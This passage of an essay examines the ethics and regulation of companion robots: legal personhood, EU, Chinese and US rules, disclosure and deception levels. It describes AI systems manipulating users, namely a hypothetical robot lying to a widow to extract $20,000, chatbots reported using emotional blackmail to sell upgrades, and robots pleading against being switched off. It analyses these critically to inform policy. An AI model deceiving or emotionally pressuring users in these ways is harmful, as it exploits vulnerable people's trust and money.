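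Musiał accepts that this makes a designer manipulative even for ensuring that an artificial person won't enjoy causing pain, although preventing harm may justify it. An account that counts this as even a small vice probably stretches the idea of manipulation too far. It is also unclear whose reasoning the designer disregards, since there is nobody to persuade before the programming. Chomanski makes a similar point when he argues that programmers can't override capacities that don't yet exist. His original charge is more plausible because it concerns makers who, for their own benefit, give a servant an overwhelming desire that it will have to struggle against if it ever wants something else.

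Chomanski doesn't think the vice justifies a criminal ban. He compares the programmers to a professor who steers a trusting student into an academic career by concealing the alternatives. The professor acts badly, but locking him in a closet for it would be excessive. But the same argument would rule out regulating unsafe toasters, which states are right to regulate, because locking someone in a closet for selling them would also be excessive. Chomanski allows that extreme servility may call for some prohibitions. He discusses one of Schwitzgebel and Garza's examples, a servant that would gladly burn off its legs to make its owner smile.

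Bales, in *Against Willing Servitude*, argues that designing willing servants violates their autonomy, so the maker is at fault and the servant is wronged. An owner could ask the robot whether it minds its work, but the maker had a commercial reason to build a robot that says it is happy, just as another maker has a reason to build one that whimpers. Anyone who discounts the whimper because of the maker's motive should also discount the robot's claim to be happy.

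## Whether the risk of manipulation is a reason to deny robots legal personhood

The law can treat something as a person without anybody believing that it has feelings. A company, for example, can own a warehouse and sue its suppliers. So someone who thinks robots have no moral status might still want to make them legal persons because it would be useful. The risk of manipulation is a reason to be careful about this, since a companion robot that could own money could ask its owner to give it money.

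### A bundle of capacities

Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, explains why the usual definition of a legal person, as anything with legal rights or duties, doesn't quite work. Cruelty laws protect the interests of animals, which on one leading theory means that animals have rights, yet judges don't regard animals as legal persons. The legal philosopher Visa Kurki therefore describes personhood as a bundle of active and passive parts. The active parts include the capacity to make contracts, bring lawsuits and answer for crimes or damage. The passive parts include the capacity to own property and the protection of one's life and liberty. No single part is necessary or sufficient. A baby is a legal person although no court would try her for a crime, and slave states punished enslaved people for crimes while generally refusing to recognise them as persons.

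Companies have only some of the rights and duties that can come with legal personhood. They can own things, make contracts, sue, and pay fines, but they can't go to prison, and unlike human beings they can have owners. Solum (1992), in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, similarly notes that these rights and duties vary with the kind of entity. Chopra and White, a computer scientist and a financial regulator, add that companies and children may need someone to act for them. A legislature could therefore make a robot liable for damage without giving it a vote, or let it hold money while someone else still owns it.

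### A gift to a robot

Suppose a widow called Ruth has lived with a companion robot for two years. The robot falsely tells her that it will start to forget her unless it gets more memory, and asks for $20,000. Ruth pays because she is fond of it.

If the robot is a product, it can't own the money. Either Ruth has sent it to an account that the maker controls, or she has set it aside "for the robot" and still owns it. If the maker has it, her family knows whom to sue. Common-law courts can cancel a gift obtained by abusing a relationship of trust, and consumer law might help too. The family could still lose. The maker might argue that nobody programmed the robot to ask and that a language model generated the line, but the maker has the money and can blame only its own machine.

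If the robot is a legal person that can own property and be sued, the money belongs to the robot. It then spends $19,500 on upgrades from its maker, which appears to have made an ordinary sale. The family sues the robot and wins, but the robot has only $500 left in its account.

This is the argument from manipulation against legal personhood: the maker keeps the gains, and the liability falls on something with nothing to lose. (If a remote operator was speaking through the robot, a human being has swindled Ruth, and the robot's status hardly matters. Kurki (2019), in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, also sets aside robots under a person's direct control to concentrate on autonomous ones.)

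Personhood wouldn't automatically protect the maker. The former federal judge Katherine Forrest explained in SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* that one legal person can own another. Whether liability passes to the owner depends on factors including whether the two kept their affairs properly separate and whether the owner could have expected the conduct. So a court might make the maker pay, but Ruth's family would also have to persuade it that the robot's liability should pass to the maker.

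Suppose one family in four sues successfully and recovers only the gift. The maker then keeps an average of $15,000 of each $20,000 gift if its robots are products, and $19,500 if they are persons and the maker cannot be made to pay. The trick is very profitable either way, but personhood makes it more so. To remove the profit, the maker of a product would have to pay $80,000 each time it lost, and a robot with $500 could not pay such a judgment.

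### The empty defendant

Bryson and two legal scholars, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, set out the liability half of this argument in 2017. Liebman cites them for the danger that powerful people could exploit artificial persons. They regard legal personality as a useful fiction that a legal system should extend to robots only if doing so serves the system's purposes. They take those purposes to be serving the interests of the persons the system already recognises and enforcing weighty moral rights. They would put human beings first when equally weighty moral rights conflict.

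They also distinguish a legal person's formal rights and duties from what happens in practice. Ecuador's constitution gives rights to nature, and these have had some effect because anyone in the country can go to court on nature's behalf. In 2011 people used this power to stop a road expansion that was damaging a watershed. Duties also need a means of enforcement, since a duty to pay compensation is worthless to the victim without a procedure for collecting it.

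Their best example is the International Tin Council, an organisation through which a group of states tried to corner the world market in tin. The Council borrowed heavily and couldn't repay its debts when the price of tin collapsed. Its creditors tried to recover the money from the member states, but in 1989 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against them because their contracts were with the Council. Courts rarely look behind a company to the people who benefit from it, which lawyers call piercing the veil, and the creditors found no rule that allowed it for this unusual kind of body.

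Bryson and her colleagues expect robots to cause worse problems than companies do. A company is run by people, whereas a robot might act for years with nobody directing it. The law could require a robot's maker to put money in an account for it, but that money can run out. A court can jail a human being who has no money, or order an apology, but neither would do much to a robot. They conclude that purely synthetic entities should never become legal persons.

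The paper is convincing about the dangers of creating a new kind of legal person carelessly, but less so as a case against ever creating one. A company sells a companion robot, updates its software and probably charges a monthly fee, so there is a company to hold responsible. A legislature that made robots legal persons could also make their manufacturers liable for them from the start, which is the rule the tin creditors needed. Bryson and her colleagues accept that very careful planning might make robots accountable, but they doubt that lawmakers would foresee every problem.

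Their argument also doesn't depend on affection, since it would be just as hard to collect damages from a robot that broke windows. But unlike a robot that only creates losses, a manipulative one can bring in money through gifts, so its maker would have a reason to want the legal shield even if the robot never had an accident.

### The case for part of the bundle

Solum asked whether an AI could be a trustee, someone who manages money for another person's benefit. He imagined this happening in three stages. At first the software helps a human trustee with investments and payments. Later it invests so well that people who set up trusts order the trustee to follow its advice. Finally someone sets up a trust without a human trustee, perhaps to save the fee or because human trustees sometimes steal.

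If a software trustee had held Ruth's savings on strict terms, it could have blocked the $20,000 payment to her robot, however sad the robot sounded. The trustee would need the power to hold property in its own name. Giving a machine part of the bundle could therefore protect people from manipulation, provided that the same company didn't make both the trustee and the robot.

Solum raised what he called the responsibility objection, that an AI couldn't compensate anyone or be punished if it failed in its duties. The usual answer to the problem of compensation is that the law could require a robot to have enough insurance to cover the harm it might do before recognising it as a person for limited purposes, much as many countries require drivers to have insurance. Ruth's family could then claim against the robot's policy.

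Insurance suits accidents better than manipulation. Insurers often refuse to cover deliberate wrongdoing, and designing a robot to extract gifts would clearly count. If an insurer did cover it, it would presumably charge more for robots that manipulate their owners into giving money, which would discourage makers if they paid the premiums. But the law could just as well require makers to insure themselves, so making the robot a legal person would only add another party to sue.

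In a footnote, Solum points out that the law could make even a tree liable for the damage from a falling branch, so that somebody would call the tree trimmers. This works only if the person who can call them loses something when the tree is held liable. Similarly, fining a robot does no good unless the fine hurts whoever can change its behaviour.

AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) describes an argument by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein that advanced AI systems should perhaps be able to own property and make contracts, so that the law can hold the systems themselves accountable. An AI with its own goals would need money or computing power to pursue them, so the threat of losing these could give it a reason to obey the law, whether or not it was conscious. This answers the objection that a robot has nothing to lose.

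This argument isn't very reassuring in Ruth's case. A robot that wants to keep its savings also has a reason to want hers, and the maker strongly influences what the robot wants. If the robot's goal is to increase the maker's revenue, a fine won't deter it once it has passed the money on to the maker. The argument works better for an AI that pursues its own ends. Even so, AI Frontiers concedes that the effect of personhood on behaviour is unclear and that today's language models probably shouldn't have personhood.

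Chopra and White make a bolder case. *Tool or Colleague*, an essay that opposes their view, quotes them as saying that "there is nothing to prevent" the law from giving artificial agents the kind of personhood it gives to children, ships and companies. They doubt that denying it to autonomous artificial agents would do much good, and call doing so "chauvinistic" at best. The precedents show that lawmakers could make robots legal persons, as Bryson and her colleagues accept, but not that it would be wise. According to the same essay, Solum himself eventually rejected the comparison with companies, because a company still seemed to him to depend on the rights and property of human beings.

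Chopra and White's other idea, which is more useful for the gift, is to treat software as a legal agent acting on behalf of a principal. A shop is generally responsible for what its sales assistant tells customers, and if Ruth's robot is the maker's agent, the maker is responsible for its plea. But the robot also acts for Ruth when it orders her groceries. A sensible rule would treat it as the maker's agent whenever the maker stands to profit. The law could adopt that rule without making the robot a person.

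### Banning the conduct instead

The law could forbid manipulation without addressing the robot's legal status. A general ban would be hard to enforce because people disagree about what manipulation is, and Ruth's family would have to show that the robot's plea was manipulative. A narrower rule would be easier to enforce. It might forbid a companion robot to ask its user for money, or to accept a gift from her, on behalf of itself, its maker or anyone who pays its maker. A court would then only have to determine whether the robot asked or where the money went.

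The rule would cover Ruth's case whether her robot was a product or a person. It would also stop some harmless requests, but an owner could still buy her robot more memory from a price list. Neither the rule nor denying robots personhood would prevent subtler influence, such as a robot that looks hurt whenever its owner thinks of cancelling her subscription.

A ban on manipulation needs a defendant who can pay. If the law treated the robot as the only wrongdoer, the maker could ignore the ban, so the penalty has to fall on the maker, whatever the robot's legal status. Once it does, the risk of manipulation is a reason to withhold two parts of legal personhood, the capacity to receive gifts from a user and the capacity to bear sole liability. It is not a reason to stop an AI from holding money as a trustee, or to deny a robot protection against gratuitous violence.

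The best argument for a blanket refusal is that it's simple. Legislators may write the exceptions badly, and companies would lobby for loopholes. No robot now on sale needs legal personhood for anything, so refusing it does very little harm today. This supports refusing personhood for now, but it doesn't show that the refusal should be permanent.

### Electronic persons and a robot citizen

The European Parliament brought the idea into politics on 16 February 2017 with a non-binding resolution on civil law rules for robotics. The resolution asked the European Commission to consider, among other possible solutions, giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the "status of electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". This proposal was meant to ensure that victims could get compensation.

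Hundreds of experts in AI and robotics signed an open letter against legal personhood for robots. *Tool or Colleague* recounts that they objected on technical, ethical and legal grounds, and called legal personality for a robot inappropriate under any legal model. Later EU proposals dropped the idea. Both sides were arguing mainly about who pays for damage, and the risk of a robot manipulating its owner into giving up her savings was at most a side issue.

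Sophia's Saudi citizenship, announced at a technology investment conference later that year, may have had no legal effect. Liebman notes that the government never released any documents supporting it, and thinks it was probably a publicity stunt. The announcement also caused anger because Saudi women needed a male guardian's permission to exercise many of their civil rights. Apart from this doubtful case, Liebman knows of no court or government that has recognised a robot or an AI as a person.

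### The American bans

According to AI Frontiers, legislators in 12 American states have introduced bills against AI personhood since 2022, and four of those bills had become law by September 2026.

| State | Position in late 2026 | Reasons the sponsor gave |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 | Protecting farming and natural resources; keeping human rights above those of animals and AI |
| North Dakota | Law since 2023, though its final text only defines "person" | – |
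| Utah | Law since 2024 | Stopping environmentalists from using personhood as a "weapon" |
| Tennessee | Law since 2026 | – |
| Oklahoma | Passed the House 94 to 2 in March; not among the four laws counted in September | Stopping companies from shifting blame to AI; confusion over AI companions |
| Ohio | Unlikely to pass before the December deadline | Only humans bear God's image |

North Dakota's place on the list is questionable. Liebman explains that its legislature removed the ban from the bill before passing it and left a general definition for interpreting the state's laws. Tennessee's bill passed 26 to 6 in the Senate and 93 to 2 in the House, according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). In *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*, Trau (2026) reported in November that the state still had no substantial AI regulation. A Kentucky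 legislator, Adrielle Camuel, was planning a bill to confirm that AI isn't a person and that nobody can use it to avoid criminal liability, according to James (2026) in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for animals, challenged Utah's law in court in January 2025, arguing among other things that the law violated the separation of powers. A trial court dismissed the case that May without deciding whether the group was right, although The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) still described it as pending a year later.

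Sponsors of laws denying AI legal personhood rarely mention manipulation. The early laws were mostly about animals and rivers, with AI added to the list. Idaho's sponsor, Tammy Nichols, did discuss robots. She claimed that a planned brothel in Texas had been about to give its robots workers' rights, but she was concerned about those rights rather than the customers. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, a study based on legislative records and conversations with state representatives, found that legislators judged personhood by genetics. They had already applied this test to embryos, and AI does not meet it because it has no human genes.

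Cody Maynard, the sponsor in Oklahoma, comes closest to the argument from manipulation. He told SAN that he wanted to get ahead of the problem so that companies "can't shift off any accidents onto the AI". He also mentioned people who try to marry AI companions and confusion over whether such systems are sentient. But he didn't argue that a company might profit from users' attachment and then use personhood to keep the money. Other bills also address marriage. Missouri's *HB 1769* would prevent any AI system from becoming a spouse or domestic partner. That might protect a lonely person from a robot's claim to marital property, though no American state allows such a marriage.

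None of the laws now in force has a sunset clause, which would make it expire unless legislators renewed it. The Regulatory Review suggests a ten-year sunset clause for Oklahoma's bill. This seems a good compromise, because it would keep companies from shifting blame to their software while making legislators reconsider the question when the machines have changed.

For Ruth, a ban on personhood would leave the law roughly as it is. Her robot couldn't own the $20,000, so its maker would be the obvious defendant, but the ban wouldn't forbid the robot to ask for the money. It might not even keep the money out of a machine's control. Yampolskiy (2018) describes legal scholar Shawn Bayern's argument that anyone can already give a computer system legal personhood in effect, by putting it in charge of a limited liability company. AI Frontiers notes that the laws against AI personhood don't address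 whether a non-person can run a company. Ruth's robot might then ask her to make the cheque out to a company it runs. Some newer bills, including those in Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin, would go further than existing laws by barring AI systems from owning property or holding corporate office.

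## Design measures against misleading robots, and the rules that require them

Governments can address the problem of robots misleading their users by regulating what robots show, say and record. Denying robots legal personhood does not stop them from misleading people. The EU's main law covers AI of every kind, and American states have mostly aimed their rules at chatbots, while China has begun to write rules specifically for robots.

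### Which rules applied in December 2026

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which requires companies to tell people when they are interacting with AI, has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a grace period until 2 December covered only the marking of AI-generated content, so robot makers couldn't use it to delay telling people they were interacting with AI.

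Stricter duties, such as risk management, don't yet apply to "high-risk" systems. An amending law called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July, moved the main deadline to December 2027, as the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL explains. For AI in regulated products the deadline is August 2028, according to Ropes & Gray's *You talkin to me*. Toys are regulated products, so the 2028 deadline applies to talking toys that count as high-risk.

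On 30 November, China's science ministry issued ethical guidelines for developing intelligent robots, according to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026). Two days later, the industry ministry announced a plan for a mandatory national standard on the ethical design of humanoids. Manufacturers do not have to follow the standard yet. The consultation that Xinhua describes, from 3 to 9 December, is about the plan to write it, although The Straits Times' *China plans rules to stop people falling for robots* (2026) calls the proposal "draft rules".

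| Rule | What it asks of a social robot or its maker | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UK principles of robotics, fourth principle | No deceptive design that exploits vulnerable users | Voluntary |
| AI Act, Article 5 | No manipulation or exploitation of vulnerability that does significant harm | Applies since February 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Tell people they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious | Applies since August 2026 |
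| AI Act, high-risk duties | Risk management and other controls | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Chinese science ministry's guidelines | Visible markers; no emotional manipulation of vulnerable groups | Issued on 30 November 2026 |
| Chinese standard for humanoids | Limits on emotional companionship, among others | Planned |
| New York's law on AI companions | Regular reminders that the companion isn't human | Applies since November 2025 |
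| California's SB 243 | Disclosure, with extra reminders for minors | Applies since January 2026 |
| US children's privacy rule (COPPA) | Parental consent before a connected toy collects data from a child under 13 | Applies; latest amendments binding since April 2026 |

### Telling people that it is a machine

In 2010, British researchers drew up voluntary principles of robotics that call for a robot's "machine nature" to be transparent. The researchers didn't object to a robot that gives an impression of intelligence, as long as its user can "lift the curtain", as Dorothy's dog does in *The Wizard of Oz*, and find out what is behind it.

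Article 50 makes a similar idea compulsory. In non-binding guidelines from July, the European Commission (2026) lists humanoid robots and robotic companion pets among the systems it covers. A maker can choose how to inform people, for example with a label or a spoken statement at the start. A notice in the terms and conditions isn't enough, and neither is a distinctive sound on its own. The robot must also identify itself when someone asks or seems confused about what it is. National authorities can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

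A company doesn't have to tell people they are dealing with a machine if that is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Visible mechanical parts help make it obvious. A robot pet that looks and behaves very much like a real animal doesn't qualify for this exemption. The Commission would also deny the exemption where the likely users include children or older people who may not realise this. A white plastic Pepper in a hotel lobby may therefore need a notice, even though most guests can see that it is a machine.

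The duty covers only AI, however, and the guidelines exclude simple automated responses. A robot cat that plays a recorded purr when stroked might therefore be exempt, although its owner could be as mistaken about it as about a more advanced robot.

Telling people that they are dealing with a machine can greatly change their behaviour when they would otherwise take it for a person. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) analysed sales calls to more than 6,200 customers. A chatbot that didn't identify itself sold as well as proficient human workers. When it said at the start that it was a chatbot, purchases were about 80% lower.

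Unlike a customer on the phone, someone with a robot in front of her can usually see that it is a machine, so telling her adds little. It may be more useful to tell her which human capacities it lacks. In *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities* (2020), van Straten and colleagues had 144 children aged eight and nine interact with a NAO robot. They made clear to some of the children that the robot had no emotions or self-consciousness, among other things. Those children saw the robot as less humanlike and trusted it less, but felt just as close to it.

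This suggests that Article 50 may require the wrong information. A child who hears "I am an AI" can still believe that an AI gets lonely. The experiment also shows why a maker might not want to say more, since a tutor needs some trust to be useful. The experiment measured what children thought and felt about the robot, but didn't test whether they would resist a request from it.

The Commission warns that frequent reminders can also cause "banner blindness", where people stop noticing a message they see too often. It thinks one prominent notice is usually enough, but expects periodic reminders where users are vulnerable or may become attached, as with AI companions.

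### Consent from people who already know

Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, argue that good disclosure still wouldn't secure informed consent. Their argument has roughly three steps:

1. Informed consent requires people to understand what they are agreeing to and to decide for themselves.
2. Social robots work by triggering social reactions that may be partly biological, and knowing that the robot is a machine doesn't switch these reactions off.
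3. So people can have all the relevant information and still be unable to take it in fully or act on it.

They call the fit between a robot's appearance and its real abilities "design congruence", and the fit between the user's understanding and the facts "perceptual congruence". Poor design congruence leads to poor perceptual congruence, and they think every social robot lacks both to some degree. A robot can also weaken its user's independence by combining a computer's reputation for objectivity with a companion's social influence.

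The second step needs the most evidence, and some of the cited evidence doesn't fit it well. In one experiment, a robot pressed people to continue with a menial task, and nearly half obeyed even though they knew they could stop at any time. Some said they didn't expect a robot to be able to respond to anything new. These people gave in to a machine they thought was too rigid to argue with, which isn't the same as reacting to it as a person. The jelly-bean experiment is better evidence, because a robot's emotional appeals worked on people who recognised that it had no feelings. But neither result shows that knowledge makes no difference, and the children who learned what NAO lacked did trust it less.

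The argument also risks proving too much, because charming salespeople influence customers who know exactly what is going on, yet adults can still consent to buy things. But Berzuk and colleagues do establish that a company's responsibility shouldn't end with a warning label. They compare robot makers to bars. A bar profits from selling something that weakens its customers' judgement, so the law gives it a duty to look after them. A company that profits when a robot makes its owner less wary is in a similar position.

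They advise being as open as possible about the pretence and confining it to matters that have little bearing on what the user is agreeing to. A fake smile may do no harm while a robot explains how to make tea, but it is more of a problem when the robot asks permission to upload video from the bedroom.

Setting limits before the robot arrives could also help. A monthly spending limit set then protects an owner who later can't resist the robot's pleas. Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026) recommend something close to this in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*. They want a dialogue before use about who is involved, what the goals are and which methods the robot may use, with example scenarios. They envisage the robot conducting this dialogue, which seems a mistake if people find it hard to refuse a robot. A person or a plain form would be safer.

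### Showing when a robot records and who controls it

Kaminski and colleagues recommend honest anthropomorphism, which would make a robot stop recording when it averts its eyes. A simpler measure is a light that comes on with the camera. Portnoff, Lee and colleagues (2015) tested such lights on laptops in *Somebody's Watching Me?*. Only 45% of people noticed the light while working on the computer, and 5% noticed it while working on paper in front of the screen. A more prominent indicator raised those figures to 93% and 59%.

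People at home often have their backs to a robot, so they would probably miss a small light on its chest. A lid that visibly covers the cameras would be clearer, and software can't fake a closed lid as it can a light. But a robot with covered cameras may bump into furniture or fail to detect that its owner has fallen.

Besides signs, China's planned standard would require automatic protection in private settings, encrypted storage of biometric data and deletion after a set time, according to Xinhua. A scrapped robot's data would have to be destroyed irreversibly, and each humanoid would carry a unique, unalterable code. These requirements would help even an owner who never notices a light, but they depend on inspectors being able to check what happens inside the machine.

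Under Article 50 of the AI Act, an organisation that uses a system to recognise people's emotions must tell them it is doing so, although the European Commission says it doesn't have to tell them why. The duty doesn't apply to purely personal use, so a care home would have to tell residents that its robot reads their expressions, but a private owner wouldn't have to tell guests at home.

Article 50's disclosure rule does not cover remote control. It requires a robot's maker to reveal that people are dealing with AI, but when an operator speaks through the robot, they are dealing with a human. The European Commission's guidelines also exempt replies that a human has properly reviewed and sent as the main party to the conversation. When 1X began taking orders for its humanoid NEO in 2025, it said that operators would connect only with the owner's approval and that owners could put parts of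 the home off limits. These controls protect the owner more than her visitors. Requiring the robot to announce an operator aloud, and to show a clear sign for as long as one is connected, would close this gap at very little cost.

### Matching a robot's appearance to what it is

Schwitzgebel and Garza, who defend the rights of possible artificial beings, propose that a robot's appearance and behaviour should provoke reactions that fit its real moral status, so a robot that feels nothing shouldn't whimper when someone switches it off. Likewise, if a company one day built a robot that could suffer, it shouldn't make the robot look like an ordinary appliance or train it to say that it doesn't mind.

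This policy is the only measure here that protects robots as well as users. Its weakness is that designers must know the robot's moral status, which nobody knows in the hard cases. Schwitzgebel and Garza accept this and add a second policy against building machines whose moral status is unclear. The first policy is easier to apply to today's robot pets, since few people think that a robot cat has feelings, but it would forbid many of the features that make such a pet comforting.

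Babel and colleagues offer designers a four-level scale based on what a robot claims about itself through its words, looks or behaviour.

| Level | What the robot claims | Example | When it might be acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing humanlike | A robot vacuum cleaner that doesn't speak | Cleaning, delivery, search and rescue |
| 1 | Humanlike features, while making clear that it is a machine | "Remember, I am just a robot but my calculations recommend..." | Most applications |
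| 2 | Goals of its own as well, without correcting the user | An exercise coach that says "I believe in you! Keep going!" | With a strong reason, such as better health or learning |
| 3 | Feelings, desires or a lasting self | "I'll be very upset if you don't" take your medication | Rare cases, such as saving a life |

Every level of the scale would require explicit consent from the user or a guardian. The scale is easy to use because a designer can apply it to a script before anyone meets the robot. For example, a vacuum cleaner at Level 0 moves to Level 3 if it says "I love to vacuum!", but only to Level 1 if it adds that it is joking and can't love anything.

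The scale's main weakness, as that example also shows, is that it doesn't measure harm. A vacuum cleaner that claims to love its work will harm hardly anyone, while a silent one that secretly films the household stays at Level 0. The scale helps designers spot what a robot pretends to be, but they need another test for what it conceals and how much is at stake.

The Level 3 example is almost the same as the care robot's line about being sad. Babel and colleagues suggest that such a line might be permissible in chemotherapy, where missed doses can be very dangerous, if the patient consents beforehand. But a patient who has agreed that the robot may pretend to be upset knows that it is pretending. If the line still persuades her, it doesn't need to deceive her, and if it persuades her only because she has forgotten the agreement, her consent offers little protection. The robot might persuade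 her just as well at Level 1 by truthfully telling her that her daughter is worried.

### Limiting emotional dependence

China's planned standard would restrict emotional displays because the ministry is concerned that "the distortion of human-robot emotional bonds" threatens human dignity, according to *Humanoid robot ethics standard* (Stan, 2026). A humanoid would have to identify itself as a robot the whole time it is on. Makers would have to limit "excessive emotional companionship" and could not encourage users to become emotionally dependent. The robot would need the user's active confirmation before intimate physical contact and would have a one-press switch to turn off its emotional mode.

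The switch is the most practical of these ideas. It lets an owner turn off the robot's shows of affection while keeping its help, and find out how much they influence her. But the people who most need the switch may be the least likely to use it. Pleading kept some people from switching off a NAO robot, and it could also keep people from switching off a robot's emotions unless the standard forbids such pleading.

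Turning off a familiar personality can itself be painful. Berzuk and colleagues describe how, in 2023, the company behind the companion chatbot Replika stopped it from having erotic conversations. Users were so upset that the company felt it had to post information about suicide prevention, and it later restored the feature for existing users. The company made that decision, whereas owners would decide for themselves whether to use a switch. Still, the case suggests that limits on attachment are easier to apply from the beginning than after years of companionship.

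"Excessive" companionship is harder to regulate because nobody has a good measure of how much is too much. A widower who talks to a robot for four hours a day may be neglecting his friends, or he may have none nearby. The standard would be better if it targeted specific conduct by companies. Babel and colleagues cite research in which Replika chatbots used emotional blackmail to keep people talking and get them to pay for upgrades. A regulator can ban robots from making people feel guilty for ending a conversation, and doesn't need to decide how much companionship is excessive to do so.

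The rule on intimate contact is sensible because a robot's touch can make people more compliant. But in care work, asking again every time the robot helped someone put on a sleeve could be tiresome. One confirmation for each task, with an easy way to stop, would be more workable.

American states rely more on reminders. New York requires companies to tell users of AI companions that they aren't communicating with a human, both at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues. The opening notice is required no more than once a day. California's SB 243 requires a clear notice whenever a reasonable person might think the companion was human. If the company knows that a user is a minor, the system must also remind them every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break.

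Neither law mentions robots. California's definition requires humanlike conversation and a relationship that continues over time, so it would probably cover a talking companion robot but not a robotic seal. The three-hour interval between reminders suits a teenager who spends an evening with a chatbot, but it would do little for someone who talks to a robot for 20 minutes at breakfast and again at bedtime, although she might be far more attached to it.

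### Banning manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act bans systems that distort people's behaviour through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or by exploiting vulnerability due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. Both bans apply even if the company didn't intend the distortion, but only if it causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

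Babel and colleagues think that a robot at Level 3 may already be illegal under this article. That seems too strong, because a robot that claims to be sad so that a patient takes a pill she needs is unlikely to harm her. The Commission takes a similar view in its separate guidelines on prohibited practices, where it concludes that a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking isn't likely to cause significant harm, even if quitting is unpleasant. The ban is much more likely to apply to Ruth's robot, which lied to get $20,000 from her.

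The harm condition protects useful robots, but it also leaves out much manipulation. A robot that makes its owner feel guilty enough to keep paying a small subscription may not significantly harm anyone, though the company could make a large profit from a million such owners. The list of vulnerabilities doesn't mention loneliness, though a court could treat it as part of someone's social situation.

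A violation would be hard to prove in any case, because an authority must show that the system impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision and that the person would otherwise have chosen differently. The best evidence will often be the company's own tests. If the company tried ten versions of a plea and kept the one that produced the most payments, its records would show both what effect the plea had and what the company knew. Requiring makers of companion robots to keep such records would make the ban much easier to enforce.

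### Children and people with dementia

Most of the rules include extra protections for vulnerable users. Xinhua reports that China's new guidelines call on developers of robots for children, older people and people with disabilities to prevent over-reliance, emotional manipulation and "improper inducement". Robots must also carry prominent markers and must not imitate a human identity in ways that could cause confusion. In the EU, notices must be child-friendly if children are likely to use the system.

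A notice that a child can understand may still undermine what makes the robot useful. Babel and colleagues give the example of an educational robot that says, "I learn so much when you read to me!" Children may read more because they believe it. Babel and colleagues call the problem of when and how to tell them the truth "Santa Claus AI". Parents control the Santa story, but a company decides what the robot says, so parents should be able to see and change its lines.

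The American privacy rule gives parents control over the data a talking toy collects, which may include a child's secrets as well as their voice. But a toy can keep every recording private and still pressure a child. In *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, found that some AI toys acted dismayed when testers said they had to leave. A ban on that behaviour would be a small burden on toymakers, because a toy can be fun without making it hard for a child to stop playing.

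Disclosure is harder with dementia because a person may not remember being told that a robot is a machine. The European Commission wants companies to adapt their information so that vulnerable people fully understand it, but someone with severe dementia may be unable to. Repeating the notice can also be cruel. A woman who believes that a robot baby is hers might feel the loss again each time it says it is a machine.

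For her, it makes more sense to place the duties on the people around her. Whoever makes decisions for her should know what the robot records and agree to its use. Staff can let her enjoy it without telling her that it is alive. They can also plan for times when it is away for cleaning or repair, since its absence may distress her. If she asks whether it is real, a gentle and truthful answer is still the best default, though a carer who knows her may have good reason to change the subject.

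### Robots that encourage healthy habits

Strict limits on persuasion could also prevent robots from doing some good. *Designing Persuasive Social Robots for Health Behavior Change* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 39 studies in which robots encouraged people to exercise, eat better, take medication or adopt other healthy habits, and sorted the robots' methods into 24 strategies.

The most common strategies don't require a robot to pretend to have feelings, so it could follow a strict rule against claiming emotions and still do most of what the robots in these studies did. They gave feedback on performance in 23 of the studies, gave instructions in 19, demonstrated the exercise themselves in 13 and explained the effects on health in 12. Only five studies had robots show empathy, for example by expressing happiness about someone's progress.

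Other strategies are honest only if the facts support them. One robot said it was the work of physiotherapists who specialise in exercise, and another told people that most others had already taken a drink. A robot's claim that it seemed to have similar ideas to people about exercising is harder to defend, because the robot presumably had no such ideas.

Xu and colleagues suggest studying robots that use more intimate methods, with lines such as "Your health really matters to me", because close partners can strongly influence each other's health. Such a line would be Level 3 on Babel and colleagues' scale, and China's standard might well restrict it in a companion robot. Xu and colleagues think negative methods such as scolding may also have a future, but they warn that persuasive robots operate close to the boundary between support and coercion.

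The evidence so far is too weak to show that lines feigning empathy are worth the risk. Of the review's 38 studies in laboratories or everyday settings, 25 consisted of a single session. A robot that gets someone to do more squats in one session may have no effect on her health a year later, and she might have done more only because the robot was new to her. The review also doesn't calculate which strategies worked best, so we can't tell from it whether robots that feigned empathy achieved more than robots that didn't.

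One of the few longer studies used a robot for six weeks to help people take their medication. If someone missed a dose, the robot contacted their carer over Skype. The carer may really be worried, so this is more honest than having the robot pretend to be sad. It also means that the robot reports on patients, so they should agree to this first and be able to change their minds.

A hospital could compare these approaches by giving one group of patients a robot that says it will be sad if they miss a pill, a second group a robot that gives only truthful reasons, and a third a phone reminder. After six months, researchers would count missed doses and ask patients what they believed about the robot and whether they felt free to refuse. If patients with the truthful robot missed only slightly more doses than those whose robot claimed it would be sad, a ban on feigned emotion would do patients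 little harm. If they missed many more, regulators would have a reason to allow an exception for treatments where a missed dose is dangerous.
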